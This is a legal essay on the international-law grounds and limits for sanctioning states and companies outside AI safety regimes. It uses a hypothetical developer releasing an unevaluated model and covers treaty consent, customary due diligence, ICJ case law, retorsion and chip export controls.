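# Sanctions against non-participants in AI safety regimes: legal grounds and limits

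## Who the outsiders are and what counts as a sanction

An AI safety *regime* is a set of AI safety rules with members. It may be a treaty between states, a national law, or a voluntary code that companies sign. A regime can require a developer to run safety tests on a model and file a notice with an authority before releasing it. A model released without the tests is an *unevaluated model*, and one released without the notice is an *unregistered model*.

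A *non-participant* is a state or company that has not joined an AI safety regime. A state outside a treaty is a *non-party*, and a company outside a code is a *non-signatory*. Members have reason to care about outsiders because dangerous models can cross borders. Outsiders can object that nobody may hold them to rules they never accepted. How far that objection succeeds depends on what the members want to do to them.

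A *sanction* is any disadvantage that members impose on an actor because of its conduct or its refusal to join. Examples include fining the actor, closing a market to it, and refusing to share test results with it. A *penalty* is a sanction meant to punish the breach of a rule. A government that calls a closed market a penalty therefore implies that the target broke a rule, which may not be true.

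### Company F and State N

A hypothetical case helps keep the legal questions apart. A group of states has concluded an agreement that requires advanced AI models to be evaluated and registered before release. State N belongs to the United Nations and the World Trade Organization (WTO) but has not joined the AI agreement. Company F has its seat in N and a worldwide turnover of €2 billion. F releases a model that has been neither evaluated nor registered. It sells access to the model in the party states and also lets anyone download the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. A user with enough computing power can run the downloaded model without F's help. Nobody has shown that the model has harmed anyone.

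The law treats the two outsiders in this case differently. N is a state that declined a treaty, while F is a company, which no treaty could have admitted. F reaches the party states through sales and through downloaded copies. Its sales create customers and revenue there, which a regulator can cut off. The downloaded copies bring in no revenue and stay where they are, whatever F later agrees to do.

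### What joining means in a treaty, a law and a code

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and states usually consent in two steps. A state first signs the treaty to show support. It later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and becomes a party once the treaty is in force. Treaties affect companies only indirectly. The clearest example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation, opened for signature. Article 3 requires each party to address the risks that private actors create, but leaves each party to declare how it will do so.

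The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* leaves parties room to decide how to cover private actors, and the declarations so far differ, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". The European Union will rely mainly on its AI Act, and its declaration covers private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, or make them available or use them there.

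National law applies without the consent of those it binds. A statute covers anyone who does what it regulates within the state's jurisdiction. F can therefore come from a non-party state and still fall under the law of every party state in which it sells. Calling F a "non-participant" in such a law is imprecise, because the law either covers F's conduct or does not. If it does, F has broken a rule by filing nothing.

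A company joins a voluntary code by signing it, and a company that declines breaks no rule. The code can still acquire some legal weight, for instance when a regulator treats signing as evidence of good practice.

### Staying out, leaving, and breaking the rules

A state that never joined a treaty, such as N, owes nothing under it. A state that joined and later withdrew owes nothing from the day its withdrawal takes effect, but under the general law of treaties it remains answerable for breaches it committed as a party. Both are non-participants. A state that joined, stayed and broke the rules is still a participant, and the other parties can hold it to what it agreed to.

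Article 35 of the Council of Europe convention lets any party withdraw quickly and without giving reasons. A party can give notice at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. A notice received on 10 January would release the state on 1 May.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is still a non-party, but it has accepted a limited duty that N has not. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points to Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

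The other complication is that some states cannot join on their own initiative. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped to draft the AI convention may sign it. Under Article 31, any other state must wait until the convention is in force and then be invited with the consent of all the parties. China is the obvious case. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study of the negotiations, notes that China was absent from them. A state can hardly be blamed for not joining an agreement that it could not have joined, and any sanction for staying out ought to take account of that.

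### What the texts of late 2026 provide against outsiders

The Council of Europe convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, deposited by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's count gives the same figures. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, so four more are required. In the strict sense it has no parties yet, and every state is currently outside it. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mostly a way for governments to signal support.

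Once in force, it would still give its members little to enforce with, even against one another:

- Each party reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that (Article 24).
- The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the text, and it can help the parties to settle disputes amicably (Article 23).
- Parties in dispute must negotiate or choose some other peaceful means; no court has compulsory jurisdiction (Article 29).
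- Each party sets up its own independent body to oversee compliance at home (Article 26).

The nearest thing to a sanction is a clause in Article 23 that allows the Conference to restrict the participation of a party that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe over a serious violation of that organisation's founding principles. A similar rule covers parties from outside the organisation. Both rules concern general misconduct, so a breach of the AI rules would not be enough by itself. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported at the time of signing that the treaty sets no particular sanctions for governments that fail to comply, and quoted lawyers at Bird & Bird who found no strict enforcement criteria in it.

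The convention provides no measures against outsiders. Article 25 instead encourages the parties to help non-parties act consistently with the convention and join it, and to include them in exchanges of information. The convention's substantive rules would also constrain F only weakly, because Article 16 calls for testing before first use only "where appropriate" and the convention creates no register of models.

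The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a pledge by companies, signed by President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signers pledge to run technical controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. It is not a law and cannot bind non-signatories, and its reported terms include no consequence for a company that stays out. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Such a law could bind companies that did not sign the Accord.

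The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also counts Japan among the endorsers, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives the same six states as Stanciuc, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists Japan only as an attendee. The developers promised to publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down.

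Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* describes the Call as a political declaration that has no sanctions or compulsory deadlines and designates no international authority with the power to order a suspension. Non-signatories, which include the United States, China, Google and Meta, therefore face no consequences under the Call. It remains open to new signers.

Whether a company or state is an outsider depends on the regime. Google and Meta belong to the Accord but not the Call, while Microsoft belongs to the Call but is not one of the Accord's six companies. The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention but has not ratified it.

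A stronger international body is still only a proposal. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 twenty countries urged UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The listed functions do not include sanctions. On the same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

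### Five responses, and the ground each needs

None of these texts provides for a sanction against outsiders, so a government that wants to impose one must find a legal basis in general international law or its own statutes. The possible responses can be roughly ranked by severity, and each raises the question of whether the target must first have broken a rule that binds it.

| Response | An AI example | Must the target have broken a rule that binds it? |
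|---|---|---|
| Withholding a benefit | The party states share incident warnings and test results only with one another | No |
| Retorsion | A party state ends a research partnership with N that it was free to end | No |
| Countermeasure | A party state suspends its treaty promise to supply N with computing capacity | Yes: N must have breached a duty owed to that state |
| Penalty | A party state's regulator fines F for selling an unregistered model | Yes: F must have broken a law that applies to it |
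| Force | A party state bombs the data centre where F trains its next model | A breach is not enough; force needs an armed attack to defend against, or Security Council authorisation |

Withholding a benefit means not giving the outsider something that members give each other. *Retorsion*, an unfriendly act that breaks no duty the acting state owes, can also take away something the target already has. In both cases legality depends on the sender's obligations and hardly at all on the target's behaviour, so N could behave impeccably and still lose the research partnership.

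A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally breach a duty to the target state but is excused because it responds to that state's own breach. It differs from retorsion, which breaches no duty owed by the sender. If a party state stops exporting AI chips to N and no treaty obliges it to supply them, the act is retorsion. If a treaty does oblige it, the act is unlawful unless N's earlier breach or an exception in the treaty excuses it. Because N is a WTO member, party states that also belong to the WTO owe it certain trade duties, even though N has declined the AI agreement.

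Penalties in this sense fall mostly on companies, because states have no legislature or police above them. The UN Charter permits states to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Council can act on a threat to peace even if the threat involves no breach of an AI rule.

*Conditional market access* means admitting a product or service only if its maker or home state meets set rules. *Blacklisting* means naming an actor on an official list so that others must or may restrict dealings with it. Either can be a mere refusal to do business or a breach of a trade commitment, depending on the sender's obligations and the measure's effects.

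For N, much depends on whether it can be in breach of any international duty. An *internationally wrongful act* is conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches an international duty binding on that state. Both elements are hard to establish here. The release was F's act, and a state is not responsible for a private company's conduct merely because the company has its seat there. The AI agreement does not bind N, so the duty must come from another source.

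A duty that binds N is most likely to come from *customary international law*, the unwritten rules that arise from general practice accepted as law and bind states generally. One such duty may be *due diligence*, which requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other states, including harm caused by private companies. Some duties are also owed to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*), so any state may invoke a breach. N doesn't breach any of these duties by refusing to join, but it might do so by failing to restrain F if the risk was serious and N knew or should have known of it.

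## When a state outside an AI treaty can break the law

State N has not consented to the AI agreement, so a charge against it over Company F's release would most likely rest on customary law, which can bind a state without such consent.

### The consent rule

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties between states, entered into force on 27 January 1980 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980). Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (a non-party) without its consent. International lawyers generally regard this rule as customary law, so it also protects states that never joined the Convention. Even if the parties to the AI agreement wrote that "all states" must register their models or, as some draft treaties do, called an outsider's release a "violation", N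 would owe them no more than before.

Under Article 35, N can take on a duty from the agreement without becoming a party, but only if the parties intend the provision to bind it and N expressly accepts the duty in writing. If the agreement offered outsiders that option, a letter from N's government undertaking to register every advanced model would be enough. Under Article 37, N could then end the duty only with the parties' consent, unless they had agreed otherwise. Rights are easier to create, because Article 36 presumes that a third state assents to a right that the parties mean to give it. The parties could promise N incident warnings without its written acceptance.

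A state's conduct rarely counts as consent to a treaty. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had accepted, through its conduct, a treaty it had signed but not ratified. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, answered that only a very definite and very consistent course of conduct could justify that conclusion. N does not accept the agreement's testing rules merely because companies in N usually follow them.

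A public promise is riskier. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the ICJ held that statements by France's president and ministers had legally bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A clear promise by N's president that no company in N would release an untested model could bind N in the same way, if the president meant it to be legally binding.

### Signing without ratifying, and leaving

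A signatory's duty under Article 18 not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A short letter can end it, such as the one the United States sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2002 about the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The duty also does not require a signatory to carry out the treaty before ratifying it. If a government signs the Council of Europe's AI convention and then lets a company release an untested model, it has probably not defeated the convention's purpose, because it could still carry out every obligation after ratifying.

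A state that withdraws still has obligations beyond answering for its earlier breaches. Article 70 preserves the rights, obligations and legal situations that arose while it was a party, so it still owes any unpaid contributions. It also remains bound during the notice period. If a state announces in January that it will leave the AI agreement in May, it is still a party when it allows an unregistered release in March. Under Article 43, withdrawal also does not affect any duty that international law imposes on the state independently of the treaty.

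States sometimes disagree about whether a withdrawal was valid. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, gives the example of North Korea, whose withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the UN does not recognise as legitimate. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, on strict conditions. Finke cautions that it is hard to foresee what would qualify under an AI agreement, but suggests that one likely scenario is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. N's progress could therefore give the parties an argument for leaving the agreement.

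### When a treaty rule becomes custom

A treaty rule can also bind a third state by becoming customary law, a possibility Article 38 leaves open. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual test in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018). A customary rule needs a general practice that states accept as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and states must follow it because they believe the law requires or permits it, not merely out of habit or convenience.

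The *North Sea* cases remain the leading example of a treaty rule that failed the test. In a dispute with Germany over how to divide the seabed, Denmark and the Netherlands relied on a 1958 convention that used equidistance, a line whose every point is equally far from the two coasts. Because Germany's coast curves inward, equidistance would have left it with a small share. The Court held by eleven votes to six that the rule did not bind Germany.

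The Court explained that a treaty rule can become custom only if it is of a kind that could serve as a general rule of law. Very wide participation in the treaty might be enough, provided it included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. A rule can form in a short time, but state practice in that time must be extensive and virtually uniform, and must show that states feel bound. The Court found that equidistance did not meet these requirements. Under the convention, neighbours had to seek an agreement before using it, and states could opt out of it by reservation. Denmark and the Netherlands cited some fifteen boundaries that followed the method, but the Court saw no proof that the states concerned had felt obliged to use it.

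Pre-release evaluation of AI models does not pass this test today, and there is far too little practice to make it a customary duty. The one binding treaty text, the Council of Europe convention, calls for testing only "where appropriate" and had one ratification at last count. The specially affected states are surely those whose companies build the most capable models. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, the next closest. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, and China took no part in the negotiations.

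National law does not fill the gap. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but that the Trump administration revoked the executive order on AI that the Biden administration had issued in October 2023. Some American states have since passed laws of their own. Many leading companies test their models before release, but what companies do does not count as state practice, and the White House Accord and the Paris Call are non-binding pledges. There is little evidence that governments believe international law already requires them to have models tested. The twenty countries that asked UN members in September 2026 to explore a standard-setting institution seem to have assumed that it does not. A customary duty to register models is even less likely, because the convention creates no register.

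If a testing rule did emerge, it would not bind a state that had clearly and persistently objected while the rule was forming. N would be exempt only if it had objected this way, since silence does not count as an objection.

### The duty to prevent serious harm across borders

States have a long-standing duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other states, and this duty might apply to F's release even though no customary rule on AI testing exists. The ICJ restated the duty in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 and traced it through three cases.

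The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned a smelter in British Columbia whose fumes damaged land across the border in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let others use its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the complaining state established the injury by clear and convincing evidence. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter.

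In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, a state's responsibility depended on what it knew. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors had died. The Court held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had given no warning. The Court said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove knowledge, but it allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence.

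The Court applied the duty of care in *Pulp Mills* (2010), where Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river that forms their border. The Court found no proof that Uruguay had failed to take due care against pollution, but held that it had still broken its treaty duty to inform Argentina before authorising the mills. It also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border.

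### How much risk, and how much care

Under the climate opinion, the duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet occurred. The Court assesses the risk by how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction, because a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" has not acted with due diligence. States must also look for the information they need to judge a risk, so N could not protect itself by deliberately not asking what F was about to release.

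Due diligence concerns conduct, so a state that did what it reasonably could is not in breach merely because harm followed. According to the Court, a careful state adopts suitable laws, enforces them, and assesses serious risks beforehand. Sometimes it must also notify and consult the states that might be harmed. States with greater resources must do more, while a state that lacks the means to understand or act on the scientific information may have an excuse. N could hardly rely on that excuse if it is rich enough to host an advanced AI developer.

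Under the opinion, non-binding standards also help determine how much care is due. In the climate context, these can include recommended technical norms and practices. By analogy, if most AI-producing states came to require certain tests, N's failure to require anything comparable could count as evidence of carelessness, even though N was not bound by the agreement containing those tests. Under the consent rule, N would still be free to choose other precautions of similar quality. Today's AI standards are too new and uneven to carry much weight in such an argument.

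F's private status would not protect N. Participants in the climate proceedings had argued that companies' emissions are not acts of the state, but the Court found this irrelevant because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate. The same reasoning would apply to F's model, so the party states would need to prove only that N had failed to take due care, not that it controlled F or approved the release.

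The law is not fully settled on whether harm must occur before a state is in breach. The climate opinion holds that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes damage, and that causation matters when a state claims reparation. But in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. That duty comes from a particular treaty, but a government defending N would cite the case. The party states would be safer relying on a specific omission, such as N's failure to assess a serious risk, than on a general failure to prevent harm that has not happened.

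### What the climate opinion means for non-parties

The climate case is relevant because the ICJ had to decide what obligations states have if they are outside the climate treaties. The UN General Assembly requested the opinion in March 2023, and 98 states and 13 international organisations took part, according to Burri (2025), in *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*. The judges were unanimous. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they often clarify binding law, as Foster (2025) notes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*.

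The Court held that customary obligations are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined a climate treaty. Foster concludes that the United States therefore remains bound by customary climate law after leaving the Paris Agreement. The Court treated the treaties as a separate source of obligations, not as universal law, and used them and the way states carry them out to help identify what custom requires.

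Under paragraph 315 of the opinion, a non-party that cooperates with the treaty members in a way equivalent to a member may, "in certain instances", count as fulfilling its customary obligations. A non-party that does not cooperate in this way carries "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies and practices conform to custom. Staying out is lawful, but it puts an uncooperative state at a legal disadvantage, because a member that complies fully and in good faith already has a strong indication in its favour.

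The analogy between climate and AI is weak, though governments in the AI agreement would like to use the same argument against N. The Court had already found that a customary duty covered the climate, and it could draw on treaties that almost every state had joined and on decades of practice under them. The Court has made no such finding about AI, which also lacks comparable treaties and practice. Until a customary duty on AI is established, N does not have to show that it complies with one, and the usual rule applies that a state alleging a breach must prove it.

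The Court also said that states "are not required to conclude treaties". Under the customary duty to cooperate on the environment, they must make good-faith efforts to find some suitable form of collective action. If a similar duty applied to AI, N could satisfy it from outside the agreement by sharing test results or joining talks on common standards. N would find it harder to defend a flat refusal to discuss a serious danger.

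The Court also treated the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system as owed to all, or *erga omnes*, because all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state may therefore invoke a breach, even if it has suffered no injury. Foster notes that scholars regard this as the first time the Court has accepted that consequence of an *erga omnes* duty. An uninjured state can demand that the breach stop and not recur, and that the wrongdoer compensate those it injured, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. The law of countermeasures governs what injured states may do beyond making claims.

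The Court's reasoning does not automatically extend to AI models, because a model is not a global commons. A model that could help cause a worldwide pandemic might concern every state in a comparable way. But if a model mainly helps criminals defraud banks in two countries, only those two countries would have a good claim to count as injured.

It is hard to predict how readily the ICJ would recognise a new customary duty for AI. Burri and his team coded the participants' submissions and found that about 80 percent wanted the duty to prevent harm to apply to the climate, while about 12 percent were opposed. The states that lost on this or one of two related questions contain about half the world's population. Only 47 percent of participants had called the human right to a healthy environment legally binding, yet the Court effectively treated it as binding. The Court cited the national laws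 of more than a hundred states, although Burri found that having such a law correlated only weakly with regarding the right as binding internationally.

If the Court took the same approach to AI, a broad majority of states might persuade it to recognise a duty over American or Chinese objections. Such a ruling would be hard to reconcile with the weight the *North Sea* judgment gave to specially affected states. Burri warns that outvoted states might turn away from climate law, or even from international law more broadly. The risk seems at least as great for AI, where so few states have frontier developers.

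### Whether the duty covers harm from AI

The most serious objection to applying all this to N is that the duty to prevent harm developed from disputes over smoke, mines and river pollution. The climate opinion refers throughout to environmental harm. F's model emits nothing, and someone must decide to use it to do harm. That harm might be a cyberattack that shuts a hospital, which is not environmental damage in the ordinary sense.

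The case law contradicts part of this objection. *Corfu Channel* was not an environmental case, and its principle concerns other states' rights in general. Human involvement doesn't take a case outside the law either, since somebody laid the mines in *Corfu Channel*. The climate opinion also cites the 1980 judgment on the American hostages in Tehran, which concerned Iran's failure to protect an embassy from private militants. Some states had argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one state to another, but the Court rejected that limit for the climate and accepted that many separate acts can together create a significant risk.

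The other part of the objection is stronger, because a general principle about other states' rights does not establish which safeguards a government must impose on software developers. Governments have been reluctant to agree on that even for cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts declared that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts with information technology, but listed this among voluntary, non-binding norms. If states hesitate to accept a legal duty to stop hackers already at work, they will be slower to accept one to screen a general-purpose model that someone might misuse later. The better view is that *Corfu Channel* supports a duty to act on known and serious dangers from AI, while a general duty to evaluate every advanced model would be new law.

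Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that states have a duty to regulate AI, including the work of private companies. They start from the claim that AI poses a nonzero risk of human extinction, though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. They then contend that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty about a catastrophic threat does not justify waiting. They derive the duty to regulate from the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

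The argument has the advantage that it does not require damage to the environment, and N would be bound even without the AI agreement, provided that it had accepted the relevant human rights law. But in its climate opinion a few months later, the ICJ gave precaution a smaller role, as a guide to how much care an existing duty requires. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction, whereas the likely victims of F's model live all over the world. And because the argument covers only threats of extinction, the party states would need another basis for complaining about the many models that could cause grave damage without posing such a threat. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the human rights system has not yet dealt with AI as an existential risk.

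Finke, writing a year later about a treaty to limit AI development, expects signatories to put pressure on other states to sign. Such pressure would make little sense if those states already owed the same duties. Governments would probably behave as Finke expects, because pressing N to join takes less proof than accusing it of a breach.

### What the party states would have to show about N

Suppose that a party state nevertheless accuses N of breaking international law through its handling of F's release. It would have to establish each of the following points:

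1. Customary law requires N to take care against the kind of harm in question. A warning that the model could help someone to release a dangerous pathogen is a stronger starting point than a complaint about misinformation, since the harm is physical and plainly serious.
2. F's model creates a significant risk of that harm. The missing evaluation does not prove this, because an untested model may be harmless. The party state can, however, download the weights and test the model itself.
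3. N knew of the risk or should have known. F's own announcements might be enough, and so might test results that the party state sent to N's government.
4. N failed to take steps that were reasonable for a state with its resources. Before the release, N could have required a risk assessment. Afterwards it could order F to stop selling access and distributing the weights, and it could warn other states. It could not recall the copies already on other people's computers, and due diligence does not demand the impossible.

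The claim fails on the facts given. F released a model that had not been evaluated or registered, but the agreement requiring those steps does not bind N. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous or that N had reason to think so.

The position would change if a party state tested the model, found that it gave real help in making a biological weapon, and sent N the evidence, but N still let F keep distributing the model. N would have known of a grave danger on its territory and done nothing, much as Albania did. A court could find a breach on those facts without deciding that all AI models need testing. N would probably have a good defence if it had its own safety law and its regulator had carefully examined F's model and judged the risk acceptable, even if the regulator turned out to be wrong and F had never filed anything with the agreement's register.

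Compensation would be harder to obtain than a finding of breach. The ICJ requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. If a criminal used a downloaded copy of the model to attack a hospital in a party state, N would argue that the criminal had caused the damage and could have used another model. Other causes would not automatically excuse N, but the party state would still have to connect the attack to N's failure to act. It could hardly do so if the criminal had downloaded the weights before N had any reason to know they were dangerous.

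## Withholding chips, money and access

Even if State N has broken no rule, the party states can respond with retorsion, because they are free to withhold whatever they do not owe it. General international law does not oblige a state to give aid, admit foreigners, share technology or trade. A party state could therefore end a research grant to N's universities, refuse visas to Company F's engineers, and stop its export bank from financing F's next data centre. It would not have to prove that F's model is dangerous, or give any reason. In practice it would give one, because N needs to know what it is being asked to do.

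### Economic pressure and non-intervention

The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice (1986) decided after the Reagan administration tried to weaken Nicaragua's left-wing government. The United States stopped economic aid in 1981, later cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 percent, and imposed a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985. It also armed rebels and mined Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of the economic measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to unlawful intervention.

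The principle of non-intervention bars a state from coercing another state in matters that the other is entitled to decide freely. The Court's examples include choosing a political and economic system and making foreign policy. It held that American support for the rebels broke this rule, but that the economic measures did not. It added that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it.

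This helps the party states' case, because a full embargo is far harsher than refusing chips to one company. But the Court gave almost no reasons and did not say how much economic pressure would be too much. Whether to join the AI agreement is a question of foreign policy, so N could argue that measures meant to make it sign interfere with a choice that must remain free. That argument would be strongest if the party states cut off food or energy until N signed. It is weak against a refusal to supply advanced chips, which would slow N's AI industry but leave its government able to decide whether to sign.

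The Court also rejected American complaints about Nicaragua's military build-up, because only rules that a state has accepted can limit its armaments. By analogy, N is free to host advanced AI developers, but nobody is obliged to supply them.

### Promises that limit what a state can withhold

The US embargo on Nicaragua was nevertheless unlawful, because a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation guaranteed freedom of commerce between the two countries. The United States gave notice to end the treaty on the day it announced the embargo, but the treaty required a year's notice and so still applied. The International Court of Justice found a breach by twelve votes to three, according to its summary of *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*.

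The Court rejected the claims against the other economic measures. It held that the sugar cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that ending aid could do so only in exceptional circumstances, because aid is voluntary. It found that American opposition to loans from international institutions had too little to do with the treaty. The Court also limited the duty of friendship to the specific fields that the treaty covers, rejecting Nicaragua's argument that a friendship treaty rules out every unfriendly act.

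The treaty had an exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The Court held that the United States could not be the only judge of what was necessary. Nicaragua's policies had been consistent for four years, and no evidence showed how they had become a threat in May 1985. Some other treaties cover measures a party "considers necessary", which gives governments more discretion. If N has a treaty with the older wording, a party state would need evidence about F's model before relying on the exception.

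A state can withdraw from such a treaty by giving notice and waiting out the notice period. In October 2018 the ICJ ordered the United States, under a 1955 treaty with Iran, to remove obstacles to trade in medicine, food and aircraft safety parts. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

Investment treaties can apply once F, a company from N, has invested in a party state. The state will seldom breach one by refusing F a permit for a new data centre. But if it seizes a data centre that F already owns, it may have to pay compensation, and F can often bring that claim itself before arbitrators. WTO rules also restrict import and export bans, with exceptions that include security.

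A party state may stop lending to N, but it is less clear whether it may freeze reserves that N's central bank keeps there. States owe each other immunity for such property, and lawyers disagree about whether this immunity protects it only from courts or also from a government's freeze order.

### The dispute over unilateral coercive measures

Many governments, including those of China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, reject the view that economic pressure is lawful whenever no treaty forbids it. They use the term *unilateral coercive measures* for economic sanctions that states impose without the Security Council's authorisation. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly adopted resolutions against such measures, over the opposition of the United States and most European states.

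The critics rely on the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which bars states from using economic measures to coerce another state into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. They argue that the UN Charter entrusts sanctions to the Security Council, and that powerful states act alone to avoid a vote there. They also point out that ordinary people may lose medicine or income because of a dispute between governments. Since only states with large markets or scarce technology can apply much pressure, they consider the practice incompatible with the equality of states.

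Governments that use sanctions answer that every state chooses its own trading partners. They argue that the UN Charter lets the Security Council oblige all members to impose sanctions, but does not stop a single member from refusing to trade. They cite the *Nicaragua* judgment and note that General Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations. These governments usually exempt food and medicine, but banks often refuse to handle exempt payments for fear of making a mistake.

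The critics have not shown that customary law forbids economic pressure as such. Custom requires consistent practice, and some of the critics apply the same kind of pressure. Russia, for example, banned many food imports from the EU and the United States in 2014 after they imposed sanctions on it over Ukraine. The objection is stronger against a near-total embargo intended to dictate a government's policy, because the ICJ regards the 1970 declaration's principle of non-intervention as part of customary law. The party states would be safer if they withheld only things connected with advanced AI and offered to restore them once N adopted equivalent safeguards, even if it did not sign the agreement.

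### Who controls the chips

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold from an AI developer because a few companies control the supply. The online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, describe this concentration. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, using a process that probably only two or three plants support. ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States adds that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the high-speed memory that AI chips need. The members of an AI agreement could withhold little unless they included the countries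 where these companies are based.

The MIRI team's draft treaty would let members sell chips and chip-making equipment to one another but not to non-parties. It would presume approval for chip sales between members but not for equipment sales, since a state might join, build its own factories and then withdraw. Non-parties could still rent chips located in member states, where inspectors would monitor their use, though the team suggests in its notes that members could ban this too. New members would also get access to shared computing clusters, to give outsiders a reason to join.

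These measures are all retorsion as long as the members have not promised N otherwise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a longer version of the plan, which adds economic sanctions and visa bans. These are often lawful on the same basis. The longer version also provides for disrupting dangerous projects, which requires a different legal ground.

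Chip denial would affect F's next model more than the one it has released. F could keep using the chips it owns until they fail or become obsolete, and the downloaded copies would be unaffected. The MIRI team also accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the members' advantage in computing power, though it expects this would take many years for a state with few chips.

### How an export licence works

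Governments usually withhold chips through export licensing. Sellers need a licence to ship a listed chip to certain destinations or customers, and officials decide each application under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse almost every application. Under case-by-case review, they may approve a sale if the seller and buyer meet certain conditions.

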